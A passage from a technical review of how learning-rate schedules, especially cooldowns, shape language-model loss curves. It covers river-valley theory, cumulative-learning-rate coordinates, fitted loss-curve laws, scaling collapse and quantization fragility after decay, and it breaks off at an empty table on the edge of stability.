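| 200 steps at 0.1, then 200 at 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

Cutting the learning rate lowers the loss by nearly a third while the model learns almost nothing. The run that stays at 0.1 moves ten times as far, but its loss barely improves. Ranking the models by loss alone would therefore put the less advanced one well ahead. The later cooldown in the last row ends at an even lower loss, as expected if the model made progress during the plateau.

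The drop is also reversible. If the rate returns to 0.1, the jitter is back to within 2% of its old level after about 20 steps.

### Which predictions a cooldown improves

So far the jitter has had no content, but Wen and colleagues link steepness to the kind of token that the model predicts. They use an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. If $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$, the curvature of that city's loss at the minimum, summed over all directions, is

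$$1-\sum_j P_j^2$$

If a city's residents are split evenly between two names, the loss for predicting a resident's name has a total curvature of 0.5. If 99% share one name, the total curvature is about 0.02. Predictable facts therefore form the flat riverbed, and ambiguous continuations form the steep sides. The model needs small steps to learn the exact odds of an ambiguous word, because large steps overshoot them.

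To test this, they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on sentences naming a resident of each city, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay. The decay helped more for cities whose residents had more varied names (rank correlation 0.388). For cities where the names were nearly fixed, the model trained with decay was slightly worse on average.

Uneven curvature can make one group of predictions improve during a cooldown while another stays the same, even when only the learning rate changes. An observer might well mistake this pattern for a developmental stage in which the model learns particular content.

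The result also limits what the account can explain. If the plateau is the better phase for learning predictable answers, a cooldown should not suddenly improve them. In the OLMo-2 1B runs described earlier, accuracy on addition jumped during a final phase that combined new data with a decaying learning rate. Sums have a single right answer, so the theory offers no obvious reason for the jump. That slightly favours the new data as the cause, but the evidence is weak because the result concerns names of cities' residents, which are very different from arithmetic.

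### Looking for the valley in trained networks

Wen and colleagues also looked for the valley in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it at a constant learning rate, took the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the two checkpoints sit on opposite sides of a valley. They then trained a branch from the 20-billion-token checkpoint with a decaying rate, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the end of the branch.

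Both results fit the account, but neither is specific to it. In any bowl where the parameters jitter around a centre, the loss will dip between two noisy checkpoints, whether or not the landscape also has a river.

*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows the loss surface more directly, with plots for a 210-million-parameter model at the beginning, middle and end of its cooldown. In each plot, one axis runs from the last checkpoint before the cooldown to the final model, and the other follows ten optimiser steps from the checkpoint being plotted. The first plot shows a valley along the line to the final model. The valley is fainter in the second plot, and the third shows only a basin.

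Dremov and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the river valley. The steep walls are informative, because the choice of axes doesn't guarantee them. The descent towards the final model is weaker evidence, because that axis ends at a point they already knew had a lower loss. Each plot also covers only two of 210 million directions. The valley runs *along* the line that the cooldown followed, but if the cooldown had only lowered the parameters down the valley sides, it should have moved them across the valley. The plots therefore fit better with a cooldown that also moves the parameters some way downstream.

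Dremov and colleagues' comparison of cooldown shapes supports the same conclusion. All the shapes lowered the learning rate to zero over the same number of steps, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) followed each shape closely on the way down. The final perplexities differed, so the final learning rate alone does not determine the loss. To find out why, they ran each shape with nine data orders and averaged the parameters of the resulting models, which cancels much of what is specific to each run. They call the loss that averaging removes the variance, and the remaining gap to a better-trained reference model the bias. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer tended to have less bias and more variance, and the best shapes balanced the two.

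### Cumulative learning rate and the noise ratio

The theorems separate the sum of the learning rates from the current rate. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, turn this into two coordinates that also cover changes in batch size:

$$T_k = \sum_{s<k}\eta_s, \qquad r_k = \frac{B_k}{\eta_k}$$

Let $T_k$ be the cumulative learning rate up to step $k$, and $B_k$ the batch size at that step. A step at rate $\eta$ with batch size $B$ advances $T$ by $\eta$ and adds noise with variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. The noise variance per unit of $T$ is therefore proportional to $\eta/B$, or $1/r$, where $r = B/\eta$. In this theory, two schedules with the same history of $T$ and $r$ should give the same loss.

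If $T$ were all that mattered, runs that reached the same $T$ would have the same loss. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a 30-million-parameter model with plain SGD at a constant rate for 196,608 updates and copying the checkpoint into eleven branch runs. All of them used batches of eight sequences and read the same stream of text. In each branch the learning rate fell as a power of the additional cumulative learning rate:

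$$\eta = \eta_0\,X^{-\vartheta}, \qquad X = 1 + \frac{T-T_{\text{fork}}}{1024\,\eta_0}$$

Here $T_{\text{fork}}$ is the value at which the branches split. The exponent $\vartheta$ ranged from 0, a constant rate, to 2. Every branch stopped at $X = 15$ and so ended with the same cumulative learning rate, but the losses differed. The faster the rate fell, the lower the loss, with smaller gains at high $\vartheta$.

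Plotting a run against cumulative learning rate corrects for how far the parameters could have moved, but the schedule can still bend the loss curve by changing the noise.

The experiment used a single seed. More importantly, its branches trained on different amounts of text, because a run with a smaller learning rate needs more steps to reach the same sum. The formula implies that the constant-rate branch took about 14,300 updates and the branch with $\vartheta = 2$, which had the lowest loss, took about 1.15 million, so the latter trained on about 80 times as much text. In the theory, the extra steps only average out the noise, but the experiment can't rule out that the model also learned something from the extra text.

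A second experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same text in two ways, lowering the learning rate at a fixed batch size or increasing the batch size at a fixed learning rate. For example, ten updates with 16 sequences each at a learning rate of 0.0005 correspond to one update with 160 sequences at 0.005. The text, the cumulative learning rate and the ratio $r$ all match. The two loss curves differ when plotted against steps but nearly coincide when plotted against cumulative learning rate. A batch-size increase can produce the same drop as a cooldown without any change in the learning rate, so a search for schedule effects has to cover both.

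The right coordinates depend on the optimiser. With Muon, which some recent large runs use, Wang and colleagues had to replace $T$ with the sum of *squared* learning rates and $r$ with $B/\eta^2$ to make the curves coincide. They found these replacements by calibration rather than by derivation. AdamW, for years the standard optimiser for language models, may resemble Muon in this respect. When Dremov and colleagues enlarged the batch during an AdamW cooldown, the best learning rate grew roughly with the square root of the batch size, which keeps $B/\eta^2$ constant.

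The choice matters in practice. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a Pythia run, the sum of squared learning rates grows by a factor of about 6.4, while the plain sum grows by a factor of 3.7. An eightfold batch-size ramp like SK Telecom's reduces noise as much as dividing the learning rate by 8 under the SGD ratio, but only as much as dividing it by 2.8 under the Muon ratio.

### What functional scaling laws add

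An ordinary scaling law predicts the final loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. A functional scaling law takes the whole schedule as its input and predicts the loss at every point of the run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derive one for a model that multiplies a set of fixed features by trainable weights. Up to constant factors, the loss above its unavoidable minimum is

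$$M^{-s\beta} + (1+T)^{-s} + \int_0^T \frac{(1+u)^{-s}+\sigma^2}{r(u)}\,(1+T-u)^{-(2-1/\beta)}\,du$$

The first term is the error left because the model has only $M$ features. The second is the part of the task not yet learned, which shrinks as the cumulative learning rate grows. The integral sums the noise from every earlier moment $u$, weighted by how much of it survives until $T$. The exponent $s$ is larger for easier tasks, $\beta$ (greater than 1) is how quickly the features decline in importance, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data. Li and colleagues prove this form for hard tasks and close variants for easier ones.

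With a constant learning rate and batch size, after $K$ steps the expression reduces to

$$M^{-s\beta} + (\eta K)^{-s} + \frac{\eta}{B}\sigma^2$$

The middle term keeps falling, but the last term is a floor that more training can't lower. Once the floor dominates, the curve looks flat even though the model is still learning.

This adds a memory of past noise to the two-direction example. Noise along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-2\lambda T}$. A large model has directions of every curvature, and noise in the slowest ones lasts a very long time. The sum of these exponentials is a power law. With $\beta = 2$, the influence of a burst of noise falls to one eighth after 3 units of cumulative learning rate and to one thousandth after 99. A single exponential that reached one eighth at the same point would have fallen to about $10^{-30}$ by then.

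Loss can therefore keep falling slowly long after a cut in the learning rate, as a delayed effect of the cut. The delay lasts more steps at a lower rate because each step adds less to the cumulative learning rate. This is also why an abrupt drop to a tiny rate is a poor cooldown. It stops new noise from entering, but the updates become too small to remove the noise already there.

The features in this model never change, so it can't develop an induction head or any other new mechanism. Yet Li and colleagues show that WSD beats pure exponential decay in this model, and that exponential decay beats a constant rate, as language-model developers have found in practice. Laws of the same form also fit the loss curves of real language models. So a flat stretch followed by a steep drop is not by itself evidence of new structure.

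### What a real transition during a cooldown would look like

These models contain no developmental transitions, so they cannot show that the learning rate alone causes every drop in a real cooldown. A new mechanism might form while the noise falls, and both could contribute to the same drop. Dremov and colleagues write that it remains unclear which mechanisms change inside a model during cooldown, and their own measurements of internal features led to no useful conclusion.

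The theory makes predictions that a real transition could violate. One is that if the jitter's share of the loss is proportional to the learning rate, a small cut in the rate can remove only a small part of that share. This settles the doubt about the Agaram model, where a cut of about 7% came with a gap of 0.36 nats in validation loss. For the cut to explain that gap, jitter would have to account for about 5 nats, twice the model's entire loss, so something else must have caused most of the gap.

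Timing also helps identify the cause of a change in loss. The drop from noise removal begins when the learning rate starts to fall and follows the shape of the decay. Noise removal would therefore not explain a sudden step in the loss midway through a smooth linear decay, provided that the data, batch size and context length had stayed the same. Rerunning the cooldown with a different shape or starting point would show whether the step recurs at the same learning rate or at the same cumulative learning rate. Even a step that always came at the same low rate could be a real change in the model, if some structure can form only once the jitter is small enough. The schedule would then have caused the transition, so it would not be intrinsic.

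Raising the learning rate again is a more demanding test. If only the jitter had changed, the gain would disappear about as fast as the noise returned, which would take about 20 steps in the two-direction example and longer in a model with many slow directions. A skill that survived long after the loss had gone back up would need another explanation. Losing the skill would be inconclusive, because a newly formed mechanism might also be too fragile to withstand a high rate.

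The most convincing evidence would come from inside the model. Suppose an attention head in the cooled model copies from earlier text, and removing it takes away the new ability. If the same head did not copy in the last checkpoints of the plateau, that would suggest a transition, but jitter might have masked a head that was already there. Averaging the parameters of several plateau checkpoints cancels much of the jitter without a cooldown. If the averaged model also lacks the head, and a branch run kept at the high rate for just as long never develops it, a fall in noise is not enough to explain the change.

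## Fitted loss-curve laws as a baseline for the schedule's effect

Theory explains why a cooldown lowers the loss, but not by how much in a particular run. To estimate this, researchers fit a formula that predicts the loss at every step from the learning-rate schedule. Once fitted to a few short runs, the formula can predict another run's loss curve from its schedule alone. The residual is the measured loss minus this prediction. If a boundary in the loss curve is absent from the residual, the schedule is enough to account for it; otherwise, something else has to explain it.

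### A law with one term for the decay

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, propose the formula

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

$S_1$ is the cumulative learning rate. The first two terms describe ordinary progress, which slows as the loss approaches a floor of $L_0$. The last term is the extra drop in loss from lowering the learning rate. $L_0$, $A$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted, while $\lambda$ is a number just below 1 that the user chooses.

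$S_2$ is easier to understand one cut at a time. If the learning rate falls by $\Delta$ in a single step, then after $n$ steps that cut has added

$$\Delta\,\frac{1-\lambda^{n}}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.999$, the value in all their experiments, a learning-rate cut has had 63% of its effect after 1,000 steps. A bend in the loss can therefore come well after the schedule change that caused it, and any search for bends that coincide with schedule changes has to allow for this delay.

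Tissue and colleagues included this delay because they had observed it. When they lowered the rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. Changing how quickly the optimiser's average of past squared gradients decays made no difference. They leave the cause open, but the lingering noise in the previous section's kernel model is one possible explanation.

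Their main test used a model with 594 million parameters. They fitted the law to two runs of 20,000 steps, one at a constant learning rate and one with cosine decay, and then predicted the loss in runs of 60,000 steps under other schedules. The mean error was about 0.2%. One of the test schedules raised and lowered the rate repeatedly, which neither fitting run had done.

Researchers can't estimate $C$ from a constant-rate run, because $S_2$ stays at zero throughout. To predict the cooldown of a WSD run, they therefore need at least one other run in which the learning rate decays.

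### Worked example: a cooldown and its residual

The constants from that fit are enough to predict a cooldown:

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$$

Suppose the same model trains for 50,000 steps at the peak rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, and then for 10,000 steps while the rate falls linearly to zero. Tissue and colleagues count the warmup as if it ran at the peak rate, so $S_1$ is 10 when the cooldown starts and 11 when it ends. $S_2$ rises from 0 to 0.180. The predicted loss falls by 0.080 nats, from 2.749 to 2.669. The $S_2$ term accounts for 0.074 of this, and the increase in $S_1$ accounts for 0.006. If the rate had stayed at its peak, the last 10,000 steps would have lowered the predicted loss by 0.012.

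Under the formula, cutting the rate from its peak to zero can add at most $2\times10^{-4}/(1-0.999) = 0.2$ to $S_2$, so the $S_2$ term can lower the predicted loss by at most 0.082 nats in this setup, whatever the shape or length of the cooldown.

Now suppose that the measured loss falls by 0.150 instead, with all of the excess appearing in the third quarter of the cooldown.

| Steps into the cooldown | Learning rate, % of peak | Predicted loss | Measured loss (invented) | Residual |
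|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 75 | 2.733 | 2.733 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 2.711 | 2.711 | 0 |
| 7,500 | 25 | 2.690 | 2.620 | −0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.669 | 2.599 | −0.070 |

An error of 0.2% is about 0.005 nats at this loss, so a residual of 0.070 is roughly 13 times the law's typical error. A final loss of 2.664 would have left a residual of 0.005, which is too close to the typical error to be informative.

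The timing of the residual is more informative than its size. If it had grown steadily through the cooldown, in proportion to $S_2$, the simplest explanation would be that $C$ is too small for this run. A wrong value of $C$ would less easily explain a sudden step while the learning rate falls smoothly.

These constants hold only for the model and setup they were fitted to. Tissue and colleagues state the law for a fixed dataset, model size, peak rate and batch size, and their fitted values of $C$ range from 0.254 to 0.458 across setups. With $C = 0.254$, the $S_2$ term in the example would lower the predicted loss by 0.046 nats instead of 0.074. Using a constant fitted to another model could therefore leave a residual about as large as many of the effects people look for.

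### The multi-power law

Tissue's law can also get the shape of the loss curve wrong. In the table, its predicted loss falls by 0.016 in the first quarter of the cooldown and by 0.021 or 0.022 in each later quarter. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, compared this slow start with a real linear decay and found that the measured loss doesn't curve that way. The law can therefore leave a residual in the middle of the cooldown even when nothing unusual happens in the run, and an observer might mistake that residual for a short stage.

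To find a better form, Luo and colleagues compared each run with a constant-rate run at the same cumulative learning rate. The gap between the two losses is the part that the decay explains. They first studied schedules with a single abrupt cut. The gap opened gradually after the cut and then levelled off, at a height roughly proportional to the size of the cut. A power law described its growth better than the exponential in Tissue's law. Adding up the effects of all the cuts in a schedule gives

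$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,\big(S_W+S_1(t)\big)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k\,G_k(t)$$

$$\Delta_k=\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k, \qquad S_k(t)=\sum_{i=k}^{t}\eta_i, \qquad G_k(t)=1-\big(1+C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t)\big)^{-\beta}$$

Steps are counted from the end of warmup, and $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during warmup. $\Delta_k$ is the learning-rate cut at step $k$, and $G_k$ is the share of that cut's effect that has appeared so far, rising from 0 to 1. $G_k$ depends on $S_k$, the sum of the learning rates since the cut, whereas the corresponding term in Tissue's law depends on the number of steps. This difference matters once the learning rate reaches zero, because the parameters stop moving but Tissue's formula still predicts a falling loss, a flaw acknowledged in its own paper.

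Luo and colleagues fitted the multi-power law's seven constants to three runs: 24,000 steps at a constant rate, 24,000 steps with cosine decay, and 16,000 steps with one cut to 30% of the peak. They then predicted six other runs. Two used WSD, a schedule type absent from the fit, two had single cuts of other sizes, and two were constant and cosine runs three times as long. The next table gives both the multi-power law's errors on these six runs and those of Tissue's law, which was fitted to the same three runs with its $\lambda$ tuned.

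| Parameters | Mean error, Tissue's law (nats) | Mean error, multi-power law (nats) | Worst error, Tissue's law | Worst error, multi-power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 1.00% | 0.70% |

The worst errors matter most for finding boundaries, because a boundary is a local feature of the curve. For the largest model, the worst error of 0.70% is about 0.02 nats, so the law's prediction can be off by that much at some point in an ordinary run. Random variation between runs contributes little to these errors. When Luo and colleagues repeated a 25-million-parameter run with three seeds, the final losses differed by at most 0.0014.

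They also removed parts of the formula to see what each contributes. Without the decay term, the mean error for the 25-million-parameter model rose from 0.004 to 0.038. Cumulative learning rate alone therefore doesn't account for most of the bend that the schedule causes in the loss curve. A cruder correction, proportional to how far the learning rate has fallen, brought the error down to 0.008.

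Luo and colleagues then used the law to design schedules. They searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, trained models with it, and reached a final loss more than 0.02 nats lower than with cosine decay. The resulting schedule resembles WSD, although they hadn't fitted the law to any WSD runs. This result supports the law more strongly than a close fit does, because a formula that only described past curves would be unlikely to lead to a better schedule. They also prove that the same search with Tissue's law gives a schedule that stays at the peak learning rate and then falls to zero within two steps, which works badly in practice. Tissue's law is therefore a poor baseline for abrupt cuts, such as the fivefold one in the MiniLingua run.

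### Smaller models as the baseline

A baseline doesn't have to be a formula. If a small model and a large one train under the same schedule, and their loss curves have the same shape, the small model's curve can serve as the prediction for the large one. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that this works very precisely under certain conditions. They rescaled each curve:

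$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x\,t^\star)-L_0}{L(t^\star)-L_0}$$

Here $t^\star$ is the length of the run, $x$ the fraction completed, and $L_0$ the estimated loss that no model could get below. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. For transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters trained to predict chess moves or image data, the curves for all model sizes fell on top of one another, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

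One condition is that training length grows with model size in the way that makes the best use of computation. A common form of scaling law shows why. If a model with $p$ parameters has a loss of $L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$ after $t$ tokens, the best use of computation keeps the two error terms in a fixed ratio $r=\nu/\mu$ at the end of the run. Then

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

and the model size has dropped out. This derivation covers a constant learning rate. Qiu and colleagues argue that other schedules deform the curves of all sizes by about the same factor, provided each schedule is a fixed function of the fraction completed.

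With a decaying learning rate, the collapsed curves of different model sizes differ by less than the raw curves of a single model do between seeds, in some cases for the last half of training. This is possible because the rescaling divides each curve by its own run's final loss, so if chance makes a run's loss high throughout, the division removes that excess.

The other condition is that the learning rate and initial weights scale correctly with the network's width. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for all widths in a simpler kind of network, the curves failed to collapse, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. They conclude that bad scaling shows up in the curve's shape sooner than in the final loss.

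Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to practical language models. They divide each curve by its final training loss without subtracting a floor. Models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters then follow roughly the same curve, if they share the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the AdamW timescale

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\,\kappa\,T}$$

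where $T$ is the number of steps and $\kappa$ the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The timescale is the fraction of the run over which the optimiser in effect averages its updates. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse, because the models differ in both tokens per parameter and timescale.

Bergsma and colleagues then trained Celerity, a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, so that their loss curves would collapse onto a shared curve. During the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical instability caused a departure from that curve well before the raw loss began to trend upward. They argue that such early signs let operators repair a run sooner. The case shows that the method is sensitive, but anyone searching this residual for developmental stages would have found a boundary caused by the numerical instability.

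Collapse cancels the schedule's effect, but it also cancels any transition that comes at the same fraction of training in every model, which becomes part of the baseline and leaves no residual. A transition tied to a token count would come at different fractions in models of different sizes, so it would show as a mismatch between the curves if it moved the loss enough. At 20 tokens per parameter, for example, a change at 2.5 billion tokens would come 42% of the way through the run of a 300-million-parameter model and 3% of the way through the run of a 3.9-billion-parameter one. A match between sizes is therefore weak evidence that nothing developed, and a mismatch does not necessarily indicate a fault.

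### Different settings, same trajectory

Varying the learning rate to test a boundary also changes the timescale $\tau$, unless another setting is adjusted to compensate. Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 80 tokens per parameter, changing the learning rate in one set of runs, the weight decay in another and the batch size in a third. Runs with the same $\tau$ had closely matching curve shapes, whichever setting had been changed, which is a form of trajectory invariance. For example, doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay leaves $\tau$ and the shape of the curve about the same. Each curve is divided by its own final loss, so the comparison covers only the curves' shape, not their level.

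The formula for AdamW suggests why the two settings act together, and why they can't do so from the very start. At a constant rate, the parameters after $t$ steps are

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\kappa)^t\,\theta_0 + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\big(\text{weighted average of past updates}\big)$$

The weights in the average depend only on the product $\eta\kappa$. Weight decay also separately changes the scale of the second term, but many transformer layers are insensitive to scale because normalisation follows them. The initial parameters $\theta_0$ are not rescaled by the same factor, however, so early in training the balance between the two terms depends on the weight decay as well as the product. With $\tau = 0.1$, the initial parameters still have 37% of their weight after a tenth of the run and 5% after three tenths. The match should therefore be closest after this early period.

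A useful test of whether a transition is intrinsic has to change the product of learning rate and weight decay. If a researcher repeats a run with twice the learning rate and half the weight decay, seeing the transition at the same step proves little, because the two runs would have followed much the same path anyway. Weight decay also counts as an imposed change. In runs with a linear learning-rate decay, a larger $\tau$ shifts more of the drop in loss from late to early in the run, so two runs with identical learning rates but different weight decay can have final drops of different sizes.

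### What the residual can and can't settle

A flexible formula can hide a real transition by fitting it. In the worked example, fitting the law to the run under test could raise $C$ from 0.411 to 0.80 and match the final loss. The only remaining sign of the transition would be a mismatch in the middle of the cooldown. The law should therefore be fitted to other runs. Tissue and colleagues report that their law closely fits the published loss curves of two open models, BLOOM and OLMo. Since they fitted those curves directly, the close match can't rule out transitions in either model.

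Fitting to other runs solves only part of this problem. If some structure forms in every run once the learning rate gets low, the fitted $C$ will include its effect. The law predicts the loss that usually occurs under a schedule, whatever the cause, so a residual of zero does not mean that the loss fell only because noise decreased.

A formula with fewer fitted constants is less able to absorb the effect of a transition. To predict the loss under a new schedule, Qiu and colleagues start from the loss of a constant-rate run at the same cumulative learning rate. They then add the product of the difference in learning rate, the measured gradient noise and one fitted number. On image data, a value of 0.21 for that number worked for all their schedules, model sizes and training lengths. But they measure the noise in the run whose loss they predict, so a transition that changed the noise would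 also change the prediction.

A new ability can also have little effect on total loss. If it improves the prediction of one token in a thousand by 2 nats, the average loss falls by 0.002 nats, which is less than the typical error of either law. Even a well-known transition such as the formation of induction heads may not noticeably worsen a good fit. Olsson and colleagues' models formed these heads over a range of tokens that would correspond to steps 625 to 1,250 in Tissue and colleagues' main runs, which used 4 million tokens per step. A bump in the loss there would occupy a small part of a 20,000-step curve. The reported fit explains more than 99.9% of the variance in the loss, but most of that variance comes from the large overall fall. Neither law describes the loss during warmup, so neither can help detect transitions that happen then.

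The laws also assume that the data stay the same, but midtraining changes the data by design. Tissue and colleagues set data changes aside when they discuss restarting a finished model, arguing that re-warming the learning rate moves the loss much more than the new data do. That may hold for a mild change of text, but not for a switch to a mixture with a large share of instructions or code. If the held-out text stays the same, the residual can still be used to estimate how much of a drop the falling rate does not explain, but not how much of that remainder comes from better data, longer context or a change inside the model.

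A large residual is a reason to examine the checkpoints on either side of it, which in the worked example would be those at 5,000 and 7,500 steps into the cooldown. Finding out what changed between them requires measurements of the model itself or a second run with one thing altered.

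## Experiments that change only the learning rate

Fitted laws predict only the loss. To find out how the learning rate affects a model's other properties, researchers can train several runs with the same data and architecture and vary only the rate. If a boundary appears in one run but not in another, the learning rate is enough to cause it in that model, though other boundaries of the same kind may have other causes. Changing the rate also changes the cumulative learning rate and the AdamW timescale, so the runs differ in more than the rate itself. Each comparison takes several full runs, so most of the models are small, with between 43 and 787 million parameters.

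### An error blamed on too much data

Post-training quantization stores the weights of a finished model in fewer bits, often 3 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Rounding shifts every weight slightly, and the loss usually rises. With $W$ for the original weights and $\hat W$ for the rounded ones, the quantization error is the relative increase:

$$\frac{L(\hat W)}{L(W)} - 1$$

A rise in loss from 2.40 to 2.52 nats, for example, is an error of 5%.

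Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al. separately concluded in 2024 that the error from rounding a model's weights grows as the model trains on more text. If so, tolerance to rounding would decline as a model develops, and the small models that developers now train on trillions of tokens would become steadily harder to compress.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured quantization error in hundreds of public checkpoints from models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model with a WSD schedule. Its error rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate began to fall, the error rose far above any earlier value, even as validation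 loss improved. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew gradually during the long cosine decay and steeply during the short linear decay that followed.

That linear decay coincided with a switch to higher-quality data, so we can't use these checkpoints to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data. Other changes matter too, since in SmolLM3's later stages, extending the context reduced the error and midtraining raised it.

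### Cooling one model at several points

To separate the causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text at a constant learning rate. They started extra cooldowns from this run at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. The error jumped in every cooldown and ended at a comparable level each time, although the model had seen about seven times as much text before the last cooldown as before the first. If the amount of text were the main cause, the later cooldowns should have ended with clearly larger errors.

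Varying when a cooldown starts also tests, as described earlier, whether the cooldown created a boundary or revealed one. Here the falling rate created the jump, since nothing seems to have built up along the plateau for the cooldown to expose.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters for various numbers of tokens. Under cosine schedules, longer runs ended with larger errors, as Kumar and colleagues had reported. Under comparable WSD schedules, the error grew more slowly with training length in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. One possible reason is that a cosine decay to zero spends about the last 6% of its steps below 1% of the peak rate, so a longer run takes more steps at these very low rates. Ouyang and colleagues' approach has a different weakness because they compared checkpoints saved at different token counts, and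 in a decaying run the later checkpoints also have lower learning rates.

These experiments refute the claim that more data is enough to explain the growing error, as well as any forecast based on token counts alone. Data may still have an effect, since the error rose slightly even while the learning rate was constant, and the 70-million-parameter model's error grew with training length even under WSD. That model saw at most 625 tokens per parameter, while SmolLM3 saw over 3,000. For runs that long, the only evidence is the level stretch in SmolLM3's own curve.

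The error from rounding also depends on settings other than the final learning rate. Runs with a higher peak learning rate ended with smaller errors, and at similar validation loss, rounding harmed a model trained with a peak of 0.003 less than one trained with a peak of 0.001. More weight decay also reduced the error, though by less. Someone comparing two finished models could easily mistake the effects of these settings for a difference in how far the models had developed.

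### Why a cooled model is more fragile

A small change $\delta$ to the parameters near a minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. If rounding shifts each weight independently with variance $s^2$, the expected rise is

$$\tfrac12\,s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used a quantization method that rounds weights so as to preserve each layer's outputs, so the rounding errors aren't independent and the formula is only a guide. But the trace they measured, much like the quantization error, stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the decay. The largest single curvature was less informative because it also rose early in the constant phase, when the other curvatures stayed low. During the decay, all of the 25 largest curvatures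 rose.

In models trained at lower learning rates, rounding moved the parameters a shorter distance but raised the loss more, because the loss surface around those parameters was sharper.

The two-direction example from the theory section does not fully explain this result. In that example the curvature is the same everywhere, so lowering the learning rate reduces the loss from jitter and leaves the trace unchanged. The cooldowns of the 160-million-parameter model also changed the trace, which means the parameters moved to a region with different curvature. A cooldown therefore does more than remove noise, even when only the learning rate is changed.

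Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged recent checkpoints from the constant-rate run, which cancels much of the jitter. Averaging improved the full-precision loss, but the loss stayed higher than after a cooldown. After rounding to 3 bits, however, the averaged models had a lower loss than all the cooled ones. Averaged and cooled models thus differ in curvature, so averaging can't replace a cooldown when studying a property that depends on the shape of the loss surface.

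One such property may be the local learning coefficient that Hoogland and colleagues used to find their five stages. In theory it doesn't depend on how steep a quadratic valley is. The practical estimate does, because the sampler has a penalty for straying. If the penalty has strength $\gamma$, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

When $n\beta h$ equals $\gamma$, the contribution is 0.25. A tenfold rise in curvature would lift it to 0.45, although the exact value is 0.5 in both cases. A cooldown could therefore raise the estimated coefficient without any new structure in the model. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues didn't measure the coefficient, so this remains a prediction.

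### Leaving the edge of stability

Curvature also limits how large a learning rate can be. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so the error grows at every step if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. For example, the parameters overshoot the minimum but end up 10% closer to it when $\eta h = 1.9$, and end up 10% further away when $\eta h = 2.1$.

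Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on their whole dataset at every step, their largest curvature rises to about this limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cutting the learning rate raises $2/\eta$, so it should leave the model's curvature below the new limit.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, look for the same regime in language models, which train on small random batches and usually with AdamW. The limit of $2/\eta$ no longer applies because the batches have different curvatures, so they find the limit by simulation. At a checkpoint, they replace the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulate 25 or 50 training steps at several multiples of the actual learning rate. The smallest multiple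 at which the parameters diverge, $q$, shows how close the run is to the edge. They count a checkpoint as at the edge when $q$ is between 0.9 and 1.1.

Across more than 100 runs, they found the edge at many of the checkpoints they tested, though not at their smallest batch size or at excessively high learning rates. They then abruptly cut the learning rate in six runs of a 43-million-parameter model. Before the cut, all six were at the edge at most checkpoints.

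| Peak learning rate | Cut to | Rate after the cut | Checkpoints at the edge after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
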